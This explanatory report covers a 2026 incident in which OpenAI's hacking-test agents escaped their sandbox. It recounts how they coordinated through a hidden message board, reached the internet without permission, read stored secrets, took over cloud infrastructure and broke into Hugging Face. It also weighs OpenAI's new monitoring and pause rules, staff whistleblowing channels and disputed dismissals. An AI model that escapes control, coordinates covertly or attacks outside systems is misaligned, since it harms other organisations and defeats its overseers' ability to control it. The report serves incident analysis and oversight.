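Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had compromised its systems. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attacker had taken any of OpenAI's data.

This was a sensible thing for a customer to ask. But OpenAI was also one of the few organisations running highly capable hacking agents, and eleven days before the announcement it had discovered that some of them had taken over an internal service. It should have asked whether its own agents were behind the attack. The employees who contacted Hugging Face may not have heard of the July incident, or they may have believed that the repair had worked. OpenAI has not explained which.

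By 17 July it was too late to prevent the break-in at Hugging Face, but OpenAI could still have protected its own systems by stopping the tests. On 19 July, agents from these tests took control of part of OpenAI's cloud systems.

### 19 to 21 July: the link

OpenAI published times for the events of 19 July, so readers can follow the response almost hour by hour. All times are in Universal Time.

At 12:03 a security tool raised an alert about unusual activity involving accounts for the package service. By 14:43 agents had obtained credentials that let them read 956 stored secrets, including some belonging to the security tool. Just before 16:00 they gained full control of a machine underneath the testing environment. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert, and had blocked all new ones by the following day.

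Responders first connected these events with Hugging Face on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials after its own investigation. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence. OpenAI told the public about the incident on 21 July.

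OpenAI's accounts of who discovered what are not fully consistent. Its 21 July statement described the attack on Hugging Face's servers and then said that OpenAI's security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally", which suggests that OpenAI caught the break-in by itself. But The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Michael Dalton, an OpenAI security engineer, said at Black Hat that staff did not realise the models had escaped a second time until Hugging Face's disclosure.

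The technical report supports a narrower version of the July claim. OpenAI's own tool detected the agents' activity inside OpenAI but not the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening, and the company needed Hugging Face's evidence to be confident that the two were linked. A director who had read only the July statement would have overestimated the company's monitoring.

Once OpenAI understood how far the activity had spread, the teams involved reported regularly to its executives. By 21 July it was also briefing the SSC, the board committee that oversees safety and security. OpenAI hasn't said when the committee first heard about the incident, or whether anyone told it about the compromised service on 5 July.

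### Counting the days

The delays look like this, taking 11 July as the start of the break-in and 20 July as the day OpenAI made the link:

| Signal | Who had it | Time before the break-in | Time before the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May: message board and forbidden internet access | An internal team | 46 days | 55 days |
| 27 June: agents scanning the network | On-call staff | 14 days | 23 days |
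| 5 July: administrator-level compromise | Responders and their leaders | 6 days | 15 days |
| 16 July: Hugging Face's announcement | Everyone | None | 4 days |
| 19 July: unusual account activity | Responders | None | 1 day |

The figure of 55 days is approximate, because OpenAI dates the first sighting only to "around" 26 May. During that time, some OpenAI staff knew about a dangerous pattern of behavior in its agents, but its leaders did not. The figure doesn't measure a delay in discovering the attack on Hugging Face, which had not yet happened in May. The time before the break-in better measures the opportunity the company lost, because it shows how long each group had to prevent the harm.

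thezvi concluded after the Black Hat talk that OpenAI's supervision had failed because there was no meaningful supervision to begin with. For the agents' reasoning during these tests, that seems about right. For the company as a whole it goes too far. Staff or tools noticed something wrong in May, in June and early in July, and on 27 June the responders correctly identified what was going on. OpenAI's trouble was mostly in what happened after somebody noticed.

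Each group probably saw a different kind of problem. In May, a research team could have seen agents leaving notes for each other as a quirk of training. In June, the on-call staff saw a noisy but authorised test. In July, the responders saw a hacked server and fixed it. Each interpretation was reasonable given what that group could see, and none gave the groups a reason to meet. Only someone with all three sets of facts could have recognised a single problem that was getting worse.

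Haste may have made this harder. Helen Toner, who left OpenAI's board in 2023 after supporting an attempt to remove its chief executive, told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic were moving too fast to do things well, and that this explained the incidents at both. The executives' reply to the two e-mails fits that description, as does restarting two days after a serious compromise. But this is an inference from outside the company. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents, separately from the technical report, and that review would be the natural place to explain its staff's decisions.

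### The revised escalation protocol

OpenAI announced changes to its response process in the same technical report. Several were still plans in August 2026, when the company wrote that it "is developing" some and "will" do others.

As the main addition, OpenAI is drawing up severity levels for model behaviour, with a fixed response for each level. The behaviours that trigger a response include attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents and circumventing another company's security. Employees who see one of these would no longer have to decide whether it is worth reporting. The same process is meant to handle employee reports and alerts from automated monitors.

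OpenAI also plans to decide in advance which teams must join a response, including people from security and safety. This is somewhat weaker than naming an owner, but it should help that the company has promised to specify who may order a pause or approve a restart. It has also promised to specify who tells affected outsiders.

The time limits apply to OpenAI's expanded monitoring of what models write while they reason and what they do with their tools. OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects something concerning. Paged staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a real problem before pausing. The company is also developing a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers the page, and tools to halt every test of a given type across the company.

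Those halting tools fill a gap that the July response exposed. On 23 July staff reported that they had shut down everything running on the research prototype's family of models, but six days later OpenAI found another version still in use. Executives or directors who order a halt need to be able to trust that everything has stopped.

### Would the changes have helped?

The reporting triggers would probably have made the biggest difference in May. OpenAI's list includes unauthorised coordination between agents, which is what the internal team saw. Under the new rules, the team would have had to report it 46 days before the break-in, even if everyone thought it was harmless. This only works if researchers know the list, since they are most likely to see strange behaviour first but don't usually think about incident response. The monitors could catch what researchers miss, because they now cover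 training as well.

It is harder to say what would have happened on 27 June under the new rule, which requires a pause unless staff can show that an alert is a false positive. Agents really were scanning the network that day, but the responders had found an innocent-looking explanation. A tired responder could easily record "authorised hacking test" as a false positive and let the test continue. OpenAI should define the term so that an alert counts as false only if the behaviour didn't happen or was part of the assigned task. With that definition, the rule would have stopped the test two weeks before the break-in.

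If the response team on 5 July had been required to include alignment researchers, it would have been more likely to hear about the message board. The decision rights would have made someone clearly responsible for the restart two days later. Neither measure guarantees that the person in charge asks the right question. A simple addition would be to require a written explanation of why the agents behaved as they did before anyone can approve a restart, and to require the approver to search for earlier alerts from the same test. That search would have turned up the 27 June finding.

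Nothing in OpenAI's list directly addresses what went wrong on 16 and 17 July. When another company reports an attack by an unknown AI agent, a lab that runs hacking agents should check its own logs the same day. The check takes little effort, and Hugging Face's announcement gave OpenAI a reason to check and a rough date to search.

If the new limits had applied to the 19 July alert, and staff had used the full 30 minutes for the notification and another 30 to rule out a real problem, they would have paused the tests by about 13:03. That is an hour and 40 minutes before 14:43, when the agents were reading the company's secrets. This rough calculation from the published times assumes that staff could have stopped the tests at once, which they couldn't in July. It also assumes that the limits cover alerts from ordinary security tools. OpenAI describes them as rules for its reasoning monitors,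 though it would be odd to give a real intrusion alert a slower deadline.

### The claim of a day's warning

OpenAI says that if its current reasoning monitors had been running in July, they would have paged the security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems".

The dates make this plausible. An agent first obtained confidential information from Hugging Face's systems at 04:38 on 11 July. By then, agents had been back on the internet for just over three days, and their new message board had been running for two and a half. They also wrote openly in their reasoning about what they were doing. A minimally competent monitor would have had plenty of time and material to work with, and "more than a day" may be an underestimate.

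But OpenAI already knew what it was looking for when it made this estimate. It acknowledges that hindsight improved its searches of past records for this type of behaviour, and the same hindsight could have shaped the monitors. The report doesn't describe how the company tested the claim or give a false-alarm rate, which matters a lot for a test like ExploitGym. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, and nearly all of them would have been reasoning about how to hack something. If a monitor wrongly flagged one agent in a thousand, it would have raised dozens of false alarms about agents that were simply doing the task.

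Staff also have to act on an alert once they receive it. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, OpenAI's staff received an alert, investigated it, and understood a good part of what they saw. That was far more notice than the new monitors would have given. The extra day would have helped only if the person who was paged had stopped the test, so the claim depends on the pause rule at least as much as on the monitoring.

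In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that new safeguards had failed to keep its latest model off the internet, according to 凤凰网. A later review found other cases of unauthorised internet access that nobody had noticed at the time. It is unclear from the account whether the reasoning monitors were active in those earlier cases, so this isn't direct proof that the monitors failed. It is still a reason to treat the July estimate as unproven until OpenAI publishes results from tests that its engineers didn't know about in advance. The company did respond to the September findings by pausing the training of its most advanced models.

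None of the new rules would have changed what happened to the two employees' e-mails. The triggers depend on what models do, so they wouldn't cover a concern about what the company wasn't checking. The employees' warning had already reached people who had the power to pause a test and decided not to. Better monitoring addresses the substance of the complaint, though several months late. But the protocol doesn't say where an employee can go next if the same executives give the same reply.

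## Choosing a channel and writing down the concern

An OpenAI employee who thinks executives have mishandled a warning can still use the company's Raising Concerns Policy. The January 2026 revision (OpenAI, 2026) replaced the October 2024 version (OpenAI, 2024). The policy divides reports into misconduct and AI safety concerns. Misconduct means breaking the law or company rules, including intentional violations of OpenAI's policies on developing, testing or using AI safely. An AI safety concern is a good-faith worry that a model or product could harm customers, other people or society.

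The category matters because OpenAI sets deadlines only for misconduct reports. It aims to acknowledge them within two business days, checks that the investigators have no conflict of interest, and normally gives an update within 30 days. For a safety concern, the compliance department consults experts and considers whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. OpenAI does not regard this review as a formal investigation.

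The two employees who e-mailed executives about monitoring would probably have had no deadline, since OpenAI lists weak monitoring as an example of a safety concern. Compliance could have found that the executives had considered the matter properly and taken no further action. Somebody who can show that a colleague knowingly broke a rule should therefore name the rule at the top of the report. Presenting a mere disagreement as an accusation is a bad idea, though, because OpenAI doesn't protect reports that the person reporting knows are misleading.

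### The manager and the security team

A manager is usually the right person to approach first, and can answer a concern the same day. OpenAI prefers staff to discuss safety concerns in the ordinary course of work, because settling them takes a lot of background knowledge, and it expects managers to pass them on promptly. This works badly when the manager runs the project, or agrees with the concern but softens it before passing it up. A short e-mail after the conversation, recording what each person said, makes it harder for anyone to claim later that nobody raised the concern.

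Reporting a concern to a manager or others inside the company does not in itself protect an employee from retaliation. AIWI, a group that campaigns for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, cites research by Kohn and others on corporate retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws. In over 90% of those cases, the employee had reported internally. This doesn't show that going to a regulator is safer, because most people probably tell someone at work first.

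AIWI also warns that a company policy usually gives employees no rights they can enforce in court. OpenAI's policy bans retaliation but excludes "honest feedback or performance management" from the definition, so an employee who gets a bad review a month after complaining may struggle to prove that it was a punishment.

If the incident is still going on, the employee should page the security team before writing anything long, because responders can check the logs and cut off access within minutes. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists an emergency alerting system for potentially harmful uses of its services, separate from its general forum for safety suggestions.

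An employee who thinks responders closed a case too early should ask for a reviewer who had no part in closing it, since the security team is a poor judge of complaints about its own work. The employee should also not investigate alone, because OpenAI counts improper system access and bypassing access controls as misconduct, whatever the motive.

### Anonymous lines

OpenAI's Integrity Line takes written and spoken reports at any hour, and the company can reply without learning who sent them. OpenAI says it has no access to the metadata that would identify the sender. The compliance department runs the line, so the same people read anonymous reports and those sent to Compliance by name. When Anthropic first published its reporting policy, AIWI described the company's anonymous channel as running on NAVEX, an outside company's software.

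Anonymous reporting lines hide the sender's name, but the details of a report can still reveal it. If only four people can open a log, a report that quotes it has four possible senders. But OpenAI warns that it may be unable to investigate a report that is too vague. The sender also has to keep checking the line for questions.

Reporting anonymously can make retaliation harder to prove. An employee generally has to show that the employer knew who made the report, and a company can plausibly deny knowing who wrote an anonymous one.

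### A designated safety officer

One member of staff at Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), carries out the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's main framework for managing severe risks. Under the policy, the RSO approves relevant decisions about developing and releasing models, and receives reports that the company has broken the policy. An RSO will understand a technical complaint and can act on it, but an employee who objects to a release may be writing to the person who approved it.

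Anthropic offers staff more than one recipient for their concerns, including at least one executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). If a report concerns the RSO's own conduct, at least one recipient will be a board member. The company promises to investigate promptly, though it sets no deadline, and to protect staff from retaliation for reporting. In March 2026 Anthropic posted a revised reporting policy that added channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation. The informal route suits an employee who has only some of the facts and doesn't want to accuse anyone yet.

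AIWI noted that Anthropic's original reporting policy covered only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and that the company handled other wrongdoing under unpublished policies. A concern about a badly handled theft of customer data might therefore not qualify for this channel.

### Getting a report to directors

None of the channels in OpenAI's policy goes straight to a board member. Compliance decides whether a safety concern goes to senior leadership, the SAG, the SSC or nobody. For misconduct, OpenAI (2026) says only that it may share certain issues with the board's Audit Committee. A complaint about executives reaches the board if Compliance forwards it, and the policy doesn't specify whom Compliance reports to.

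Anthropic's directors should hear more, because they get quarterly updates on reports of noncompliance, whether or not the company substantiated them, and prompt notice of any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk. But Anthropic guarantees that a complaint will go to a director only if it is about the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). A complaint about the chief executive would go to the RSO or another executive, and both probably work for the chief executive. The guarantee also doesn't require the director to be from outside management, and Anthropic's chief executive and president have both sat on its board.

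Much less is public about the other labs. xAI, now part of SpaceX, told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies about safety, that it had a whistleblowing policy. It kept the policy private because it applied only to xAI employees, which is a weak reason, since outsiders can't judge a policy they can't read. AIWI's campaign page describes OpenAI as the only AI company to have published its whistleblowing policy, apparently not counting Anthropic's narrower one. It is therefore unclear whether employees at Google DeepMind or Meta can raise a safety concern without going through the executives it is about.

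An employee can also write to a director directly. The director may read the letter the same day, while a committee that meets quarterly might not discuss it for three months. But the director could forward the letter to the chief executive for comment, so the employee should state clearly if an executive's conduct is part of the complaint. Managers may also resent the employee for going around them. *OpenAI #8*, by thezvi, quotes Aschenbrenner as saying that his security memo was the reason OpenAI fired him rather than giving him a warning. The company disputes this.

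### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026 and gives some employees rights that don't depend on company policy. It protects a "covered employee", meaning one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This would normally include a security responder or a researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities, but not a salesperson who overhears something. The definition doesn't mention contractors.

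A frontier developer may not prevent covered employees from disclosing certain information, or retaliate against them for doing so, if they disclose it to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the reported problem. A director probably counts as a person with authority over the employee, though the law doesn't name directors. The law doesn't include journalists, outside researchers or city councils among these recipients.

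The employee needs reasonable cause to believe one of two things. The first is that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute in one of the ways the law lists, such as by carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control.

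Few incidents clearly meet that standard. The 2023 theft of research discussions at OpenAI probably would not have met it. An employee worried about the July 2026 agents would have had a better case, because the agents had attacked other systems and escaped their developer's control. The employee would still have needed to explain how this could lead to harm on that scale.

An employee can instead show reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated SB 53, which may be easier. The law requires large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a safety framework and comply with it. An employee who can point to a step the lab promised in its framework and then skipped does not have to prove that anyone was in danger.

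Large developers must also run a reasonable internal process for anonymous disclosures on these subjects. They must give the person who made the disclosure a monthly update on the investigation and any action taken. At least once a quarter, they must share the disclosures and the company's responses with officers and directors. If an employee has accused an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company doesn't have to share that disclosure or its response with the accused person.

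A covered employee's report can legally reach directors without passing through the executive it concerns. But it may take three months to get there, and the staff who prepare the quarterly file may work for that executive. An employee who wants faster action should also write to a director.

In court, the employee must show that the disclosure contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure, which is much harder than offering a plausible reason. Employees whom SB 53 doesn't cover can rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected legal violations to a government agency or a superior, but not concerns about lawful conduct.

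### Regulators, Congress and the EU

OpenAI's policy allows staff to report to outside authorities without telling the company first. It lists federal agencies, Congress and the California Attorney General's hotline, which takes reports of violations and of potentially catastrophic safety issues. An authority can demand records that a director might never see. But it may take months to act and may have few people who understand how a lab tests its models, so it is a poor first contact while an agent is still outside the lab's control.

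Federal law has no equivalent of SB 53. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill would protect people who report dangers to public safety or national security, as well as security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI technology. A warning like Aschenbrenner's about foreign theft would fit that wording far better than it fits SB 53. The bill had apparently gone no further by October 2026, when *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026) described Congress as inactive on AI regulation.

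In the EU, a 2019 directive protects more people, including contractors, job applicants and former employees, but only when they report breaches of EU law. Since August 2026, these have included breaches of the AI Act. An organisation that receives a report has seven days to acknowledge it and generally three months to explain what it has done.

Julie Menin, the speaker of the New York City Council, has proposed giving whistleblowers a share of the fines that AI companies pay for reported violations, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) reports that Menin also invited current and former staff to come forward "either on the record or confidentially". A confidential conversation with a politician may be useful, but an employee should ask a lawyer what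 legal protections apply before sharing any company information.

### The press and the right to warn

Going to the press can force a response within hours, but it gives an employee the least protection. OpenAI's policy lists media leaks of confidential information as misconduct. EU law protects public disclosure only in limited circumstances, such as when the employee has already reported the matter and nobody took appropriate action in time, or when the employee reasonably believes the public is in imminent danger.

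Until 2024, OpenAI staff could lose money for criticising the company publicly, even after leaving. That May, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to disparage it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised and said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. The company then released former employees from the promise, unless both sides had made it.

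In June 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to adopt four principles, which VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* lists. OpenAI replied that rigorous debate was crucial and pointed to its anonymous hotline and safety committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024).

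In July, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements could have penalised workers for raising concerns with federal regulators and had made them waive their rights to whistleblower rewards. The US lawmakers Warren and Trahan wrote to Altman to ask about OpenAI's protections, so that they could judge whether the federal government needed to intervene. OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy that October.

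The companies have since adopted parts of what the letter asked for:

| Request in the 2024 letter | OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy |
|---|---|---|
| No enforcement of non-disparagement terms, and no retaliation, over risk-related criticism | Bans retaliation for good-faith concerns; no mention of non-disparagement terms | Bans retaliation against people who report noncompliance, and non-disparagement terms that could discourage public safety concerns |
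| A verifiable anonymous route to the board, regulators and independent organisations | Anonymous line to Compliance; staff may also go to authorities | Anonymous reports to the RSO or another executive; quarterly updates to the board |
| Freedom to raise concerns publicly if trade secrets stay protected | Encourages debate inside the company | The limit on non-disparagement terms covers public statements |
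| No retaliation for sharing confidential information after other routes fail | No such promise, except where EU law requires it | No such promise |

The companies' reluctance to grant the last request is understandable, because a lab would have little control over its research if employees could publish secrets whenever they judged that the internal process had failed. But if the companies grant no version of the request, an employee whom everyone inside has ignored has to choose between staying silent, going to a government agency and breaching their contract.

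### Jacob Coxon's testimony

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and posted that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" by racing towards superintelligence. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). On 5 October Coxon told the New York City Council that AI companies break things and fix them later, which might suit a photo-sharing app but not this technology. Coxon also testified that humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI on the current path, and that this could end in extinction.

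Coxon made a narrower claim about Anthropic itself. In an interview with Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, he said he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would lead it to cut corners. He had worked there for only four months and left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, though he still held shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. Giving up the Anthropic shares is some evidence that he was sincere, but not that his forecast is accurate.

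Neither Mills nor Izaguirre reports whether Coxon tried Anthropic's internal channels first, so it's impossible to tell from his case whether they work. The channel for reporting breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy would have been a poor fit, because Coxon wasn't alleging a breach. A memo asking the directors to support an industry-wide slowdown would have suited his concern better, but no director could have brought about a slowdown alone.

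Anthropic had not responded to Fortune by the time the story came out. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that one employee, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Within days Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that AI development needed to slow down. At the October hearing Logan Graham, who runs the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, said the company welcomed "smart regulation" and had to work relentlessly on reducing the risks. In their reported remarks, neither executive addressed whether staff can raise such concerns effectively inside the company.

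### What to put in the memo

Whichever channel the employee chooses, the memo should let a reader who knows nothing about the incident decide what to do next. One page is usually enough for this. The memo should give the facts in chronological order, with dates, times, and the evidence for each. The employee should separate what they saw from what others told them, and say what they don't know. The memo should also ask for a specific decision by a specific date and list everyone who already knows.

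Here is an invented example from a fictional lab:

> To: Chair, Safety Committee
>
> Date: 12 March
>
> Subject: Request to pause the Kestrel agent test by 13 March
>
> On 9 March at 02:10 UTC, an agent in the Kestrel test connected to a file server outside the company. The sandbox is supposed to block all outside connections. The on-call responder graded the event Sev 3 and let the test continue. At 11:15 the head of testing lowered it to Sev 4 and closed the case. The test is still running. I read the network log and the case record (case 4471, entries 3 to 9). A colleague told me that a similar connection occurred in February, but I have not seen a record of it. I do not know what the agent sent or received. An engineer may have opened the connection for maintenance, which would make this harmless. The firewall's change log would show whether that happened, but I do not have access to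 it. Please ask the chief executive to pause the test by the end of 13 March, and to keep it paused until someone outside the testing team has checked the change log and reported to you. I told my manager on 9 March and the security team on 10 March. Security replied that it would not reopen the case. I have told nobody outside the company.

Including the harmless explanation makes the memo stronger, because the head of testing will probably offer it anyway, and a director who has already read it will know which log to ask for. If the memo's author is wrong, granting the request loses the lab only a day or two of testing. A demand to dismiss the head of testing would have turned the discussion to that person's career while the agent kept running.

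The memo leaves out motives. The author may suspect that the head of testing lowered the grade to protect a release date, but the case record shows only that the grade was lowered. If the author finds a message about the release date, they can add it as evidence.

An anonymous version would need changes, because the last paragraph alone would identify the author to the manager and the security team. The author could write that "staff have raised this with the security team" and leave out the dates, but this would make the account harder to check.

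### Handling confidential material

The example gives a case number and attaches no files, so directors can get the records through the company without the author moving them. OpenAI's policy treats taking documents outside its IT systems as theft unless the law protects it, so an employee who e-mails logs home for safekeeping may give the company a reason to dismiss them. It is safer to ask in the memo that the company preserve the records. For the same reason, a memo about a security flaw should describe what the flaw exposes but not how to exploit it.

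Reporting a concern to a director is different from sending it to an outside expert, even if both would give good advice. A director owes the company loyalty and confidentiality, and needs its information to oversee it. An outside expert usually has no duty to the company unless a contract creates one. Copying a professor on the example memo would turn an internal report into a disclosure to a third party. Contact with outsiders was an issue in OpenAI's disputed dismissals in both 2024 and 2026.

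An employee who wants a second opinion can ask a colleague who already has access, or ask the committee to hire an expert under a confidentiality agreement. Asking an outsider a general question may also be fine if it reveals nothing about the company, though at a small lab working on an unusual problem, even a general question can reveal something.

Lawyers are a partial exception. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, a person may disclose a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or a government official solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This doesn't cover disclosures to a friend who works in AI safety, or disclosures about a lawful decision that the employee thinks is reckless. The employee should see the lawyer before sending the memo, while it can still be edited.

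## Disputed dismissals at OpenAI in 2024 and 2026

OpenAI has twice dismissed safety staff over how they handled information, and both times the staff said they were dismissed because of their safety work. In April 2024 the company dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had sent a security memo to directors. On 1 October 2026 it dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni after investigating a suspected leak. Almost everything public about the reasons comes from the four former employees or from OpenAI, and each side has an interest in having its version believed.

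### The 2023 breach

The fullest account of OpenAI's 2023 breach is a New York Times report, which the Honolulu Star-Advertiser also ran as *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024). It relies on two anonymous sources who knew about the incident. They said that the hacker copied details about the design of the company's technology from the staff forum, and that executives told the staff in April 2023 and also informed the board.

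The executives did not tell the public or the FBI about the breach because no customer data had been stolen and they did not consider it a threat to national security. In their view, the hacker was a private person who had "no known ties" to any foreign state.

"No known ties" is weak reassurance because it reflects only what OpenAI had found out, and a company has few ways to investigate a stranger. The FBI investigates foreign spies and can compel internet companies to hand over records, so doubt about the hacker's identity was a reason to contact the FBI. A private individual can also sell stolen secrets. However, the report doesn't explain how the executives identified the hacker, and they may have had better evidence than it describes.

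Escalation inside the company seems to have worked. Management told the whole staff about the breach, and it told the directors without an employee having to write to them. The executives were also not alone in their low estimate of the stakes. As late as June 2024, Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told the Times that her company's latest technology would probably not be hugely harmful to society if someone else owned it.

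Some OpenAI employees were more worried about foreign theft and questioned how seriously the company took the problem. Matt Knight, its head of security, replied in 2024 that OpenAI had started investing in security years before ChatGPT.

### Aschenbrenner's memo

Aschenbrenner gave his side on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2024. According to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, he said he had written an internal memo calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithmic secrets. He said he showed it to a few colleagues and a couple of leaders, who mostly told him it was helpful. Some weeks later, after what he described as a major security incident at OpenAI, he sent the memo to a couple of board members.

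He had heard that the directors "hassled leadership about security" after reading the memo. He said leadership was then very unhappy with him, and human resources gave him an official warning. He said that when OpenAI dismissed him several months later, it told him that without the memo he would have received another warning instead.

By this account, management objected more to who read the memo than to its argument, since the leaders who saw it earlier had mostly liked it. The blogger thezvi went further, arguing that if Aschenbrenner was telling the truth, the human resources department saw the company as being in a hostile relationship with its own board and had a policy of hiding critical information from it. That is a lot to infer from one warning, since managers often dislike it when a subordinate goes around them, and OpenAI's executives had told the board about the 2023 breach themselves.

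OpenAI spokeswoman Liz Bourgeois gave the company's account in July 2024, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. She said OpenAI appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised and that "this did not lead to his separation". She said the company disagreed with many of his later claims, including his description of its security, and that it had addressed the breach and told its board about it before he joined.

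Bourgeois denied only part of what Aschenbrenner had alleged. Her statement doesn't mention the earlier warning or the remark that the memo had turned a second warning into a dismissal. OpenAI did not respond to Transformer's request for comment. Both accounts could be literally true if the company opened a case over an alleged leak and then chose a heavier penalty because of the earlier warning. A spokeswoman could then say that the memo did not lead to the dismissal, and Aschenbrenner could say that he would have kept his job without it. An employee deciding whether to write to the board would care much more about the second statement.

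The written warning, if one exists, would show what OpenAI objected to, but it does not appear to be public. Until it is, the claim of retaliation depends on a detailed account from one witness with a grievance.

### One incident or two

The Times reported that Aschenbrenner sent the memo after the 2023 breach and alluded to the breach on a recent podcast. Morris treated that sequence as causal, writing that the breach led Aschenbrenner to send the memo. On this reading, the "major security incident" in Aschenbrenner's account is the theft from the staff forum.

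If the incident was the forum breach, the dates are hard to reconcile. Aschenbrenner says he circulated an internal memo to colleagues some weeks before the incident, which would mean he was working at OpenAI by early 2023. But OpenAI says it had dealt with the breach and told the board before he arrived.

There may have been two incidents, the forum breach and a later one while Aschenbrenner worked at OpenAI. This is the simplest explanation, because both sides could then be right about their own dates. The Times would have been wrong to take his podcast remark as a reference to the forum breach, a reading OpenAI seemed to accept in its reply. But OpenAI would then have had a second major incident that it has not publicly described, which would be a little surprising given how closely reporters have covered the company's security.

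Alternatively, Aschenbrenner may have joined after the breach, written his memo, and only then learned what had happened. That would fit OpenAI's dates and the Times report, but it would mean he described an old incident as if it were new. Or Bourgeois may have been wrong about when Aschenbrenner joined. His start date could rule out at least one of these versions, but none of these reports gives it.

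If he was writing about the forum breach, the directors already knew about it, and the memo gave them an argument about its implications. If he was writing about a later incident, OpenAI's assurance that it had informed the board was about a different event, and it is unclear whether the directors first heard of the later incident from management or from him. In either case, if the directors started pressing executives about security after reading the memo, it probably contained something that management's briefings had left out.

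### The document shared with outsiders

The official reason for Aschenbrenner's dismissal was a different document, a set of brainstorming notes on preparedness, safety and security measures. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which covers the later dismissals, says he had shared the notes with three outside researchers. According to thezvi, he did so six months before OpenAI dismissed him.

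Aschenbrenner says that he removed the sensitive details first and that sharing such documents was "totally normal at OpenAI at the time". He says OpenAI objected to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence (a machine that can do anything the human brain can do) by 2027 or 2028. He replied that the company had already revealed this timeline by publishing a goal of solving alignment, the problem of making AI do what people intend, within four years.

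He has a point, since anyone could have counted four years forward from 2023. But a research goal is not quite the same as a planning date. A competitor might discount a public target as publicity but take seriously an internal document showing that the company was planning around 2027. Even so, that line would be weak grounds for dismissing someone if it was all OpenAI had, and only Aschenbrenner has said that it was.

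Press reports described the leak differently. The Information's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* broke the story, and according to Morris's summary of its reporting, the alleged recipients were journalists. Aschenbrenner mentions only outside researchers. Bourgeois's statement, as the Times quotes it, doesn't mention a leak. Talking to a reporter is much harder to defend as normal practice than sending a draft to three researchers, so it's unfortunate that OpenAI left this unclear.

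Aschenbrenner also says that before his dismissal a lawyer questioned him about much more than the document. The lawyer asked for his views on AI progress and government involvement, whether he and his team were loyal to the company, and what he had been doing in November 2023, when the board briefly removed Altman. Aschenbrenner was one of the few employees who had not signed a letter calling for Altman's return. An investigator might ask about loyalty to find a motive for leaking, but his opinion of government involvement seems less relevant to who received a document. If he remembers the interview accurately, it is some of the better evidence for his claim that the dismissal was politically motivated.

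### The 2026 investigation

On 1 September 2026 The Information published an article about the technique behind Astra, a new OpenAI model. The model's design reportedly improved its performance but made its reasoning steps less visible to humans. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak and tried to trace the source, according to Free Press Journal's summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation.

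That month, OpenAI's security team called Korbak, Wang and Balesni into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that the company found their chats with Greenblatt used disappearing messages, which Signal deletes automatically after a set time. Free Press Journal reports such chats for only "some of them".

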